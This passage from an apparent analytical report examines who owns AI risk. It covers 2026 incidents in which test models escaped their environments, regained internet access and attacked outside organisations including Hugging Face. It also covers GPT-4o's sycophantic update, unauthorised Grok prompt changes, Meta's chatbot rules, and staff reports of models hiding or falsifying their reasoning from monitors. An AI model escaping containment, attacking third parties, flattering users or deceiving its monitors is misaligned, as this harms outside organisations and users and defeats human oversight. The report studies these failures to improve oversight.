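This kind of failure is more familiar than OpenAI's. The supplier knows how its environment is set up but may not know how capable the new model is, while Anthropic knows the model but may take the supplier's word about the network. Each can reasonably assume that the other has checked, as two teams inside one company often do. In the Australian guidance's terms, the supplier might be the control owner, but Anthropic would still be the natural risk owner because it decides whether to run its model in that environment. The organisations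 that Anthropic's models broke into had no say in how the two companies divided the work.

There was also a gap in reviewing transcripts. Anthropic already had the evidence in its stored transcripts before OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look. No person could read all 141,000 of them, and storing them does not make anyone responsible for doing so, but a company can make somebody responsible for searching them and following up on the results.

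The changes that followed are clearer for disclosure and oversight than for the link with the supplier. Anthropic published its findings between July 30 and September 9, and promised in September to admit embedded outside assessors. It did not pause as OpenAI had. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic argued in August that its safeguards prevented the kind of misaligned behaviour that might require such a pause. Yet in September it concluded that its models' behaviour in the four incidents had been misaligned. The two positions are compatible if the safeguards were missing from those tests or were added later, but then Anthropic's August claim held only where it had installed them.

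Before each hacking test, one named person at Anthropic could try to reach the internet from inside the test environment to confirm that it has no connection, regardless of who built the environment. This routine check would address the original fault better than a pause or a new committee. It is unclear from Anthropic's public statements whether the company has adopted such a rule.

### Where a clearer owner would have helped

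The missed Anthropic check is one of the simplest arguments in these events for giving a risk a named owner. The danger was well understood, the test would have taken little effort, and it was most likely missed because nobody was responsible for it. The models' behaviour would have done much less harm in a closed environment, even though a named owner would not have made them behave better.

At OpenAI, the best opportunity was the restart on July 7. Two days earlier, responders had found that agents had compromised a shared service, and engineers had since fixed the faults they knew about. Restarting the tests meant accepting whatever risk remained. An executive who had to sign off on it would have had a reason to ask what else staff had noticed about the same agents, and the records of the June investigation contained the answer. Agents regained internet access the day after the restart.

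The executive might still have approved it, because the repairs probably looked adequate and the flaw the agents later used was unknown at the time. But someone who knew that agents in separate tests were sharing what they learned would have had reason to keep the tests closed for longer, or to search for other ways out. If that search had succeeded, Hugging Face might have escaped the attack.

The case for ownership is weaker for June 27. The staff on call had most of the facts and judged that the test could continue. A more senior owner with the same facts, and a schedule to keep, could easily have agreed. Ownership helps when it brings together information or attaches consequences to a decision, but much less when competent people misjudge a new kind of problem.

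No choice of owner would have helped during the attack, because nobody at OpenAI knew about it. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. That may be optimistic, because the company is assessing its own system, which it expanded after seeing what went wrong. Even so, better monitoring would have helped more during those few days than any change in the organisation chart.

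The sighting in May is the hardest case. A named owner might have received the report sooner, but would probably have been as puzzled as the engineers were. Companies need a rule for what happens when nobody can explain such a signal. OpenAI's 30-minute rule serves this purpose for its most serious automatic alerts, though it causes some false alarms. If OpenAI also applied the rule to what employees notice, a team that saw the same traffic again could stop the run without first understanding it.

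## AI releases where approval was missing, overruled or wrongly given

The models in the 2026 incidents caused damage during tests. A public release normally needs someone's approval, so it should be easier to find out who gave it. In four episodes between 2022 and 2025, Microsoft reportedly tested a model without the required approval, OpenAI released one despite its testers' doubts, an xAI employee bypassed the reviewers, and several departments at Meta approved rules that the company later called a mistake.

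### A safety board that others could bypass

OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest backer, had a joint Deployment Safety Board that was supposed to review new models for major risks before public release. In November 2022, Microsoft was publicly testing a chatbot for its Bing search engine in India. According to Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India*, the chatbot already had problems like those that became notorious after its wider launch in February 2023. After that launch, Microsoft had to limit conversations to five turns.

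Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI, said in 2024 that some colleagues believed Microsoft's test of Bing in India used an unreleased version of GPT-4, then OpenAI's most advanced model. He had heard that Microsoft never obtained the safety board's approval. According to his account in a New York Times article republished by NZ Herald, the board learned of the test from reports that Bing was behaving strangely, and then did nothing to stop Microsoft from releasing it more widely. A Microsoft spokesman denied that the test had used an OpenAI model, and said that a predecessor of the board had approved the first GPT-4 product in early 2023. Microsoft reportedly withdrew its denial about the test soon afterwards.

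Kokotajlo's account is second-hand, but it describes two failures. Microsoft could start the test without the board's approval, and the board did not object when it learned of the test. Requiring a named owner at Microsoft to show the board's approval before switching the model on would have prevented the first failure. Preventing the second required a board willing to delay a product that Microsoft badly wanted.

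OpenAI's own directors were also poorly informed. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of reporting by Keach Hagey of the Wall Street Journal, reports that Altman told them in the winter of 2022 that the joint safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later learned that it had approved only one. Altman also had not told the directors about the Indian test. The directors got their information about the safety board through the chief executive, a weakness Schuett hoped internal audit would correct.

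A dispute arose over whether the safety board had to review GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of the model. Hagey reported the dispute in March 2025, and it came up again in May 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Musk, an OpenAI co-founder who now runs a competitor, accused the company of abandoning its charitable purpose. *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) describes sworn testimony by Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer. Murati said Altman had told her that the legal department had cleared a new model to skip the safety board, and that she did not believe he was telling the truth. She had checked with Jason Kwon, the general counsel, and found that his account and Altman's "were not the same thing", according to *Former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati testifies under oath that CEO Sam Altman* (Shopifreaks,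 2026).

Musk's lawyer went further and contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review, Piedmont Exedra reported from the courtroom. Murati's reported testimony supports only part of this. It shows a disagreement about whether the model needed a review but does not establish whether it eventually had one. She also testified that her problem with Altman was "about Sam creating chaos" and not about safety, according to Slashdot's *Sam Altman's Management Style Comes Under the Microscope At OpenAI Trial*. She had wanted him to remain chief executive, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). The jury rejected Musk's claims (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*), but it did not have to decide whether the model needed the board's approval.

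Even on the facts nobody seems to dispute, OpenAI had a body to review models but had not settled who could exempt a model from review. Whoever has that power can make the reviewers irrelevant without overruling them. A lawyer was also an odd choice to decide on exemptions. A general counsel can say whether a contract or a law requires a review, but whether the model is safe enough to skip one is a different question. OpenAI could easily have solved most of this by requiring anyone who granted an exemption to put it in writing and send it to the safety board. Murati found the discrepancy just by asking the person whose opinion Altman had cited.

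No known harm came from GPT-4 Turbo, so the dispute is evidence about OpenAI's process but not about whether that process affected safety. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model proved safe. Musk's side paid him $1,500 an hour, and he assumed that its version of the facts was true. The principle is still reasonable, because people who skip a review cannot know in advance that the model will be harmless.

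In the spring of 2024, OpenAI began setting up the Safety and Security Committee, a board committee that can now reverse leadership's decisions. Its chair, Zico Kolter, sits on the nonprofit's board but not on the company's, according to Courthouse News. That gives the committee some distance from management, but it still has to hear about a release in time. Getting such information was the old directors' main difficulty. Natasha McCauley, who voted to dismiss Altman in 2023, testified that the directors had come to doubt whether they could trust what he told them.

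### GPT-4o and the testers who felt uneasy

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, on April 25, 2025. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By OpenAI's count, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

OpenAI published two post-mortems. In the shorter one, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), it said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In the longer one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it was unusually frank about how it made the decision.

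Before a launch, OpenAI ran automated tests of skills such as mathematics and coding, had experienced staff talk to the model, and checked its safety. It then ran an A/B test, which meant giving the model to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with reactions to the existing version. Only some of the safety checks could block a launch, and those mostly concerned harm by malicious users. Staff measured hallucination (making things up) and deception mainly to track progress. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy, although its written standards discouraged it and employees had been discussing the risk for some time.

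The automated results looked good, and the users in the A/B test seemed to like the update. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none explicitly reported sycophancy, and some were more worried about tone and style. OpenAI therefore had to decide whether to hold back the update because of a vague impression that contradicted the test results. OpenAI launched the update and later called this "the wrong call".

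The A/B test results were less independent of the model's training than they looked. The update trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of its answers, and OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the training signal that had limited sycophancy. The A/B test then relied on the same sort of ratings, along with users' preferences between answers and their patterns of use. A model trained to please users should do well on such a test, even if it has become more sycophantic. The expert testers were the only reviewers who didn't rely on this kind of user feedback, so their opinion deserved more weight than its vagueness suggested.

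It is harder to say that the decision was unreasonable at the time. Suppose one update in twenty has a serious fault, and testers feel uneasy about 80% of the faulty updates and 30% of the sound ones. An update that makes them uneasy has only about a 12% chance of a serious fault, so an owner who cancelled every such update would mostly cancel sound ones. But a short delay to investigate would be worthwhile if the fault would do more than about eight times as much harm as the delay, assuming the investigation would find it. For a product with 500 million users, asking the testers exactly what felt wrong seems worth a week's delay.

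OpenAI corrected the mistake quickly. It watched how people used the model for two days after the launch and by Sunday, April 27, had concluded that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours. Somebody clearly had the authority to withdraw the model and used it. But a quick withdrawal is enough only when the harm can be reversed, and some users may already have acted on what the model told them.

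Afterwards OpenAI made hallucination, deception, reliability and personality possible grounds for blocking a launch. It committed to blocking launches because of indirect measurements or testers' impressions, even when A/B test results are good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process, let volunteers try some models early, and explicitly approve each model's behaviour.

This is an improvement, because an employee who wants to stop a launch can now cite a rule. But OpenAI did not say who gives the explicit approval or who decides that an impression is strong enough to block a launch, and it did not give the testers a veto. A manager who hears that a model feels slightly off will have less excuse for ignoring the testers, but will still have to choose between their impressions and the numbers.

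### An unauthorised change at xAI

A developer can change a chatbot's behaviour without a new model by editing its system prompt, the standing instructions added to every conversation. The edit takes minutes. At about 3:15 in the morning on May 14, 2025, somebody at xAI, Musk's AI company, changed the prompt of Grok, the chatbot that answers users on the social network X. Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa when users asked about other things.

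xAI explained in a public statement that the change had violated its policies. The company had a review process for changes to the prompt, and the employee had circumvented it. xAI did not name the employee or say who should have approved the change. It was also the second such episode in about three months. In February, users found that Grok's instructions told it to ignore sources accusing Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation, and an xAI co-founder, Igor Babuschkin, said an employee had made that change without asking anyone.

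After February, xAI knew that one person could alter what Grok told millions of people. A rule requiring review was not enough, because the software evidently did not enforce it. A decision right over the prompt means little if other employees can change the prompt anyway. xAI lacked a control owner, in the Australian guidance's sense, responsible for ensuring that unreviewed changes could not go live. Most software companies routinely do this by having the system refuse any change that a second person has not approved.

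In May xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts, add checks to stop employees changing them without review, and have staff monitor Grok's answers around the clock. On July 8, Grok posted antisemitic remarks on X, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised and traced the behaviour to an update made late the previous evening to code that fed Grok its instructions. The update, which was active for 16 hours, had restored old instructions that made Grok imitate the tone and opinions of the posts it was answering, including extremist ones.

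xAI had at least partly kept its promise to publish Grok's prompt, because outsiders could read a recent line in it that told Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims if it could support them. But the old instructions that xAI blamed had come in through a different piece of code, so reading the public prompt would not have revealed them. Sixteen hours is a long time for a round-the-clock monitoring team, even though much of it fell overnight in California. xAI's explanation does not make clear whether the team missed the posts or noticed them early but lacked the authority to switch Grok off.

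xAI's promise about review is the hardest to check. The company did not describe the July update as unauthorised, so the update may have passed a review. If it was reviewed, xAI had fixed the fault it found in May and still released something worse, because the reviewers either did not understand what the old code would do or were not looking for it. If it was not reviewed, the new checks covered the prompt but not the other code that could change it. In both cases, the prompt's owner would have needed responsibility for everything that reaches the model as an instruction.

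### Rules that everyone had approved at Meta

In August 2025, Reuters reported on "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages. It set out which chatbot answers the staff and contractors building and training the company's chatbots should treat as acceptable. According to Reuters, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved the document. It listed "romantic or sensual" conversations with children as acceptable, and it allowed a chatbot to help a user argue that Black people are less intelligent than white people.

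Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. It removed the passages about romantic conversations with children after Reuters asked about them, and a spokesman said the examples were erroneous and inconsistent with its policies. Later that month, Meta said it would train its chatbots to avoid romantic conversations with teenagers. It does not seem to have said publicly who wrote the examples, who read them before approving the document, or whether anybody objected.

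The spokesman's description is hard to reconcile with the list of approvals, because several departments had approved the document and their approval was supposed to catch errors. The reviewers may have read the passages and thought them acceptable, or many of them may never have read the passages closely. The document reportedly cautioned that it did not describe ideal or even preferable answers, which may have made it easier to approve an unpleasant example as the outer limit of what a chatbot could do.

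Sah and Stiglitz's arithmetic helps to explain how that could happen. Three independent reviewers who each catch 70% of faults together catch about 97%, but only if all three check everything. If each reads a different third of a long document, every passage gets one reading and the three together catch 70%, the same as one reviewer reading the whole document. Specialists can divide the work in this way without meaning to. A lawyer asks whether an answer would break the law, an engineer asks whether contractors can apply the rule consistently, and a policy specialist considers how politicians might react. All three can honestly approve the document without any of them having decided that a chatbot should flirt with a child.

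The chief ethicist's approval counts most against the view that naming an owner is the answer, because someone with that title would be an obvious choice to own such a risk. We can't tell from the title whether the ethicist had time to read 200 pages, could have refused approval, or would have faced any consequences for giving it. A useful approval would have been narrower. If Meta had required one executive to sign a statement that the rules on conversations with children were acceptable, that executive would at least have had to look at them.

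### What a clearer owner could have changed

Some of the four cases support clearer ownership more strongly than others. The table shows what an owner could have added in each case and what would still have been missing.

| Case | What a clearer owner could have added | What would still have been missing |
|---|---|---|
| Bing in India and GPT-4 Turbo | One person who must show the safety board's approval, or a written exemption, before launch | A safety board willing to refuse, and directors who hear from it directly |
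| GPT-4o | A person with a reason to ask the testers what felt wrong | A test for sycophancy, and better judgement |
| Grok | Someone responsible for blocking unreviewed changes | Software that enforces the rule, and reviewers who understand old code |
| Meta's chatbot rules | One signature for the rules on children | An approver who reads them and is free to refuse |

The argument is strongest for the safety board and for Grok in May, because in both cases people acted without the approval the rules required. Someone could have prevented this by checking that an approval existed and making the launch impossible without it, which would not have required wisdom or bravery.

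Someone at OpenAI could have stopped the GPT-4o update, although the company has not named the person or group. That decision-maker heard the warning, weighed it and made the wrong decision. Naming the person responsible might have encouraged more care, but it might equally have encouraged them to follow the A/B test, since an executive who delays a popular update because a few colleagues have a bad feeling takes a bigger personal risk than one who trusts the test results. Rosenbacke and colleagues warn about this kind of choice, in which people pick whatever is easiest to defend.

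More signatures clearly would not have solved the problem at Meta. A single approver might have done better, depending on why the existing approvers failed, which outsiders do not know. If nobody read the passages, one accountable reader would probably have caught them, since they are not subtle. If the approvers read the passages and agreed with them, the problem was the company's values, and a single owner chosen by the same management might well have shared those values.

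### Why failures cannot show how often ownership works

All four cases are in this section because something went wrong. Readers can learn from them how approval can fail, but they are little use for estimating how often clear ownership prevents harm, because nobody has counted the releases that went well.

Suppose that AI companies make 1,000 releases, 40 of them fail badly, and investigators find no clear owner for 30 of those 40. How strongly this supports naming owners depends on how many of all 1,000 releases had no clear owner.

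| Releases without a clear owner | Failure rate without an owner | Failure rate with an owner |
|---|---|---|
| 500 of 1,000 | 6% | 2% |
| 750 of 1,000 | 4% | 4% |
| 900 of 1,000 | 3.3% | 10% |

The same 40 failures could occur whether ownership cuts the risk by two-thirds, makes no difference or triples it. Studying the failures in more detail would not show which row is right, because the missing number concerns the other 960 releases. Few published frameworks name a risk owner, which makes the lower rows plausible.

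After an accident, people look for confusion about who was in charge, and in a large company they can nearly always find some. They might find just as much if they looked after a successful release. For example, OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since launching it in ChatGPT, and it reported testers' doubts about the one that failed. If the testers had been equally uneasy about the others, their warning would have been much less useful as a sign of trouble than it seems now.

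Companies also differ in what they reveal. Outsiders know that anybody had doubts about the update only because OpenAI published a post-mortem. A more secretive company could have overruled a much clearer warning, and outsiders would think nobody had foreseen the failure. Public cases therefore over-represent companies that explain themselves, face lawsuits or have employees who talk to reporters.

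A single case can still disprove a general claim. Meta's rules show that approval by several departments and a chief ethicist is not sufficient, and the Grok episode in May shows that a review rule without technical enforcement can fail. Neither case shows how often such failures happen.

### Releases that somebody held back

The evidence would be less one-sided if it included cases in which an owner stopped or delayed a release. A few such cases exist, but they are harder to find because an unreleased model harms nobody and rarely makes the news.

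If Hagey's reporting is right, OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board had approved only one of three enhancements to GPT-4 when the chief executive told the directors that it had approved all three. Kokotajlo said that safety procedures at OpenAI rarely seemed to slow anything down. Both accounts can be true, but a board that withheld two of three approvals was not simply approving whatever it was given. It is not clear whether the other two enhancements were unsafe, or whether OpenAI released them anyway.

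In July 2025, Altman announced that OpenAI would delay a model whose parameters it planned to publish for anyone to download, because it needed more time for safety tests. The company released the model the following month. This is close to what advocates of ownership want, because a named person with clear authority postponed a launch and publicly gave a reason. The reason was also sound, since nobody can recall a model after thousands of people have copied it. But a chief executive may have several motives for a delay and will naturally prefer to mention safety.

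A month after Grok's antisemitic posts, Microsoft was deciding how to offer a newer version, Grok 4, to customers of its Azure cloud service. Harikrishnan (2025), in *Microsoft Slows Rollout of Elon Musk’s Grok 4 AI Model*, reports that Microsoft chose a limited preview over a full launch because of safety concerns. Earlier that year it had been quick to add new models. Microsoft was also more careful with Grok 4 than it had been with its own chatbot in 2022, when it reportedly skipped a safety board to test it. Microsoft may have learned from experience, but it also had less to lose with Grok 4, because Azure customers could choose from many other models. The difference could therefore be explained by incentives as easily as by ownership of the risk.

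OpenAI's pauses in 2026 are the costliest examples, though they mostly stopped training and testing rather than a release, and they came after its models had attacked another company. Outsiders don't know what would have happened without the delay in any of these cases, and OpenAI and Microsoft have not said which individual, if any, owned the risk. A developer could fairly easily provide this missing information by recording, for every release that reaches final approval, who decided, what warnings that person had seen and whether the release changed as a result. It would have to write the entry before launch, when nobody knows which releases will turn out badly.

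## What staff report about raising and escalating concerns

A developer's record of the warnings a decision-maker saw before a release leaves out the warnings that never reached that person. Only employees know how many there are. Researchers have interviewed technology workers about this, and during 2026 some staff at OpenAI and Anthropic described their experiences in public or to reporters. A common complaint is that employees can raise a concern but have little power over what happens next.

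### Owning ethics without authority

For *Owning Ethics*, Metcalf, Moss and boyd (2019) interviewed 17 people who worked on ethics at large technology companies with offices in California. Two were outspoken employees who supervised nobody. The rest were team leaders or senior staff whose jobs included some responsibility for ethics.

In these companies, owning something meant overseeing work on it across several departments, usually without sole responsibility. That is weaker than ISO's definition, which requires authority. The interviewees had to negotiate for the power to approve a project. They also struggled to establish where ethics belonged in the hierarchy, because the work of legal, policy, safety, research and product design teams overlapped with theirs. It was often unclear whether an ethics owner should report to a technical executive or to someone like the chief executive or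 the general counsel.

Performance reviews made ethics owners' jobs harder. At the meetings Metcalf and colleagues attended, ethics owners nearly always discussed how difficult it was to include a measure of ethics in annual reviews. Their coworkers were rewarded for revenue, launches and clicks, so Holmstrom and Milgrom's model would predict that ethics got little attention. A senior research leader said people would skip any ethics process that slowed them down and added nothing, "because they don't have to".

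Checklists, training and codes of ethics rely on individual engineers to make good decisions. Metcalf and colleagues also worried that this lets a company treat a problem as one person's failure instead of a fault in how it is organised. But one interviewee saw responsibility move up at mature companies, from engineering managers to boards, executives and general counsels, who in some countries are liable for violations. This is one person's impression, but it fits the idea that people take ownership of a risk once it can hurt them.

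*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), a qualitative study of AI ethics workers, found that companies had ethics policies that were only loosely connected to what they built, much as Meyer and Rowan would have predicted. The workers had little formal power, so they relied on influence and personal charisma, and they often took high personal risks when they pressed their case. The risk could be especially acute for people from marginalised backgrounds.

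Other researchers also looked to the organisation for an explanation. In *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2020) interviewed practitioners about which company structures helped or hindered their work on responsible AI, and which ones they would prefer. Widder, Zhen and colleagues titled their 2023 study of software engineers' ethical concerns *It's about power*.

This research mostly describes an earlier period. The ethics owners of 2019 were responding to scandals over personal data, biased software and military technology, whereas OpenAI's head of safety can now veto a training run. The interviews also can't show how common the problems were, because Metcalf and colleagues chose people who had made ethics their job or their personal mission. There does not seem to be a comparable interview study from 2025 or 2026 of the staff who handle severe risks at the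 leading developers. The older work still describes well how a company can appoint someone to own a risk without giving them authority over it.

### What experts recommended in 2023

*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) surveyed experts on which of 50 safety practices AI laboratories should adopt. Of the 92 people invited in the spring of 2023, 51 replied, including 25 who worked at laboratories. The response scale ran from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), with 1 meaning "somewhat agree".

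| Practice | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Assess risks before deployment | 1.9 |
| Pause development if a model shows dangerous capabilities | 1.6 |
| Have a board risk committee | 1.4 |
| Appoint a chief risk officer | 1.4 |
| Have an internal audit team | 1.3 |
| Adopt enterprise risk management | 1.0 |
| All 50 practices | 1.4 |

The experts therefore supported risk officers and board committees, but no more strongly than the average practice on the list. Only 4.5% of all ratings were negative, and Schuett and colleagues suspect that abstract wording made it easy to agree. For example, a respondent could favour a chief risk officer without deciding whether that officer should be able to stop a launch. A quarter of respondents answered "I don't know" about enterprise risk management, the highest share for any practice.

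Laboratory staff were more enthusiastic about the list as a whole than academics. They seemed less keen on pausing after finding dangerous capabilities, rating it 1.4 on average, compared with 1.9 for everyone else, but there were so few respondents that the difference could be due to chance.

The survey measures what experts think, and an expert can sincerely recommend a board committee without having seen any evidence that such committees prevent harm. Schuett and colleagues also acknowledge that they probably favoured experts they already knew. The results show that people in the field already broadly agreed on which posts AI companies should have. This helps to explain why European regulators and SaferAI later looked for much the same ones, but it isn't evidence that the posts work.

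### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Korbak was the technical contact for METR.

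Korbak said OpenAI told him the reason was how he had communicated with METR, but did not specify which statements it meant or when he had made them, and put nothing in writing. He pointed out that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working on commitments between companies to preserve people's ability to monitor what AI models are doing. He said OpenAI told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. Wang said she was told the reason was that she had accessed an executive's email.

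Korbak and colleagues gave more detail in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, including the board's Safety and Security Committee. They write that Balesni had discussed his work with board members and top executives, checked in with his managers and removed sensitive details before sharing documents. They also write that Wang had been given access to the executive's inbox for recruiting, and that the IT department failed to remove her access when she asked. When she accidentally opened a sensitive email, she told the executive within minutes. All three deny leaking information to the press.

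OpenAI rejects this account. In *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, Chan (2026) quotes its statement that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The company said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) adds OpenAI's claim that the three broke its policies more than once and mishandled information beyond their work with an outside evaluator. OpenAI also gave NPR an internal memo in which a research leader wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

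Outsiders can't tell who is right. The researchers have an interest in a flattering explanation, and OpenAI has an interest in denying retaliation. OpenAI may have had good reasons for not publishing its evidence, which concerns confidential material and the conduct of former employees. But it could still have given each of the three a specific written explanation, which Korbak says he never received.

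The letter is more useful as evidence about rules. By the researchers' own account, staff at OpenAI could raise safety concerns internally and disagree openly until the dismissals. They say the trouble arose over contact with outsiders, and that OpenAI was still developing its policies for the Hugging Face investigation while it was under way. OpenAI says its policies are clear. If experienced safety staff could not tell what the rules allowed, their colleagues will probably avoid anything that might break them, including some conversations OpenAI would want them to have.

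Korbak and colleagues fear that this has already happened and that former colleagues are now afraid to speak. The volunteer's dilemma illustrates how much such fear could matter. With ten employees, the chance that nobody reports a problem rises from 17% to 46% if a colleague's dismissal convinces them that speaking up would hurt them half as much as having the problem reported would benefit them, rather than a fifth as much. The chance would rise even if OpenAI had dismissed the three for entirely proper reasons, because it depends on what the remaining staff believe.

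Nobody seems to have measured whether OpenAI's staff became quieter. The three also worried that the company would use their dismissal to end its work with METR. Instead, it signed up METR and three other assessors in November. But its limits on Apollo Research's conversations with staff are clearer and more restrictive than the rules Korbak describes. California's new law would probably not protect an employee for reporting a concern to METR.

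### Doubts about models that nobody outside has seen

Seven weeks after the dismissals became public, more than two dozen unnamed sources told Axios that many Anthropic and OpenAI employees no longer believed the companies' most powerful internal models could be released safely (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*). Researchers had seen models hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted to stop training new models. Several employees thought executives no longer appreciated how serious the risks were.

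OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold back "even when it costs us" and had already delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security. Anthropic also objected that keeping a model inside the company does not make it safe. That is a fair point after a summer in which unreleased models attacked other organisations.

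These employees seem to have had a way to raise their concern. Staff at both companies were openly debating it, and Anthropic's head of alignment research had written in September that development was quickly becoming too fast to keep safe. Their complaint was about what executives would do with the warning. An escalation path can work as designed and still bring a concern to someone who disagrees, and a better path would not change that person's mind or incentives.

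It is hard to know how many people share these doubts. The 25 sources would represent 25 worried employees if every worried employee were willing to talk to a reporter, but 1,250 if only one in fifty were. Some of the sources also worked outside the two companies. An open letter from July gives a firmer count, although it made a different point, calling for slower development of the most advanced AI. NPR reports that over a thousand staff at leading AI companies signed it, and Korbak and colleagues put the number from OpenAI at 394.

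Signing an open letter is also safer than objecting alone, because a company can dismiss three people much more easily than 394. But hundreds of people can usually agree only on something general, such as a request for slower development. A letter is therefore a poor way to report a specific fault, such as a filter that fails in Welsh.

Jacob Coxon took the more drastic step of leaving Anthropic after three years and posting his warning on social media. AP's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that 100 million people saw his posts. No internal channel could have reached that many people. NPR reports that the Hugging Face attack contributed to his resignation, and that lawmakers took notice. But an employee can use this method only once, and then loses access to the test results that made the warning worth hearing.

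### What a working path needs

If a tester finds on Monday that the filter fails in Welsh, and their manager wants to launch on Thursday, the warning has to reach somebody who can delay the launch. Otherwise the tester is no better off than the ethics owners of 2019. The person who receives the warning needs a deadline for replying, because if they are still "looking into it" on Thursday, they have in effect approved the launch. The tester also needs a way to raise the problem without going through their manager, and good reason to believe they won't lose their job for using it.

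The table compares these conditions with Anthropic's and OpenAI's safety frameworks and public statements. The companies' employment policies may offer more.

| Condition | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| A recipient with authority | The Responsible Scaling Officer, under the policy in force until February 2026 | Senior reviewers who can veto a training run, under the September 2026 guidelines |
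| A deadline for a reply | None apparent | 30 minutes for the most serious automatic alerts; none apparent for employees' warnings |
| A route around the line manager | Anonymous reports to the officer, and a promised route to board members for complaints about the officer | A board committee that can reverse leadership's decisions, with no apparent public procedure for staff to reach it |
| Protection from reprisal | A promise to protect people who complain about the officer | A statement that it does not dismiss people for raising concerns |

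Anthropic's older policy gave a fuller description of how employees could raise concerns than anything in OpenAI's column. But it mainly covered breaches of the policy, and a problem such as a filter that fails in Welsh may not count as one.

Deadlines are the weakest point at both companies. OpenAI has set a deadline for staff to respond to automated alerts, but apparently not to concerns raised by colleagues. The monthly updates that California requires are too infrequent to help when a launch is days away. A company could promise a written answer from a named person within one working day, and delay the launch if none arrives. Some of these delays would prove unnecessary, but an executive could end any of them by reading and answering the warning.

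A written promise to protect staff who raise concerns is easy to make and proves little until someone relies on it. OpenAI's memo about not dismissing people for raising concerns would reassure staff more if someone other than management had checked it. For instance, the Safety and Security Committee could review the dismissal of any safety employee before it takes effect and record whether it was connected to a concern the employee had raised. It could do this without publishing confidential evidence, but employees would have to trust the committee's independence, which critics already question.

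Even if an escalation path had met all four conditions, staff might not have used it to report the signals that OpenAI missed in May 2026. The engineers who saw them were apparently puzzled rather than afraid, and people rarely use a protected channel to report something they don't think is important. Testimony is misleading here because employees who speak publicly nearly always knew that something was wrong. It also leaves out most successes because, as Metcalf and colleagues noticed, technology companies rarely discuss products they chose not to launch.

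Confidentiality makes all these accounts hard to check, whether they come from anonymous interviewees, unnamed sources or a company that won't disclose its reasons. A survey of all staff would avoid some of these problems because it would include people who never resign, lose their jobs or call a reporter. A developer that runs the anonymous surveys suggested in the European Code could publish the response rate and the share of employees who had kept a safety concern to themselves in the past year. Publishing these figures wouldn't reveal anything about its models.

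## What accident investigations in other industries found about ownership

Official investigators can often get past the kind of confidentiality that makes staff accounts at AI developers hard to check, because they can read internal emails and interview nearly everyone involved. Their reports on a lost Space Shuttle, a fatal crash by a self-driving car and a $5.5 billion bank loss show ownership of a risk failing in different ways. NASA's Shuttle programme controlled both the launch schedule and the safety rules. Uber had given the job of safety manager to the person already running its road tests. Credit Suisse lost the money despite having all three lines of defence.

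### Columbia and the missing photographs

On February 1, 2003, the Space Shuttle Columbia broke apart during re-entry, killing all seven astronauts. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), insulating foam had come off the fuel tank 82 seconds after launch and made a hole in the left wing, which later let in hot air. The board held more than 200 formal interviews over nearly seven months. In the second part of the report, *Why The Accident Occurred* (2003), it concluded that NASA's culture and structure had as much to do with the accident as the foam did.

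NASA staff noticed the foam strike on film the day after launch. None of the film showed the damage clearly, so engineers wanted the US military to photograph the wing in orbit. Managers received three separate requests. The first came from the chair of the group that studied the film. The second came from a manager at the main contractor, on behalf of engineers on the Debris Assessment Team, which was analysing the strike. The third came from the team's co-chair, Rodney Rocha, who emailed a manager in the engineering department because the managers running the mission had taken little part in the team's work. On January 22, after calls from two Shuttle managers, the military began planning to take the pictures. NASA cancelled the request within 90 minutes.

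Linda Ham, who chaired the team managing the mission, had asked colleagues whether anyone had a "requirement" for the pictures, and those she asked said no. She never asked the Debris Assessment Team, and later said publicly that she had not known it wanted the pictures. The engineers learned that they needed a "mandatory" reason, which they could hardly give without seeing the damage. Rocha wrote an email calling the refusal "bordering on irresponsible" but did not send it, because he did not want to bypass the chain of command. NASA's most senior safety official heard about a possible request and deferred to the Shuttle's managers.

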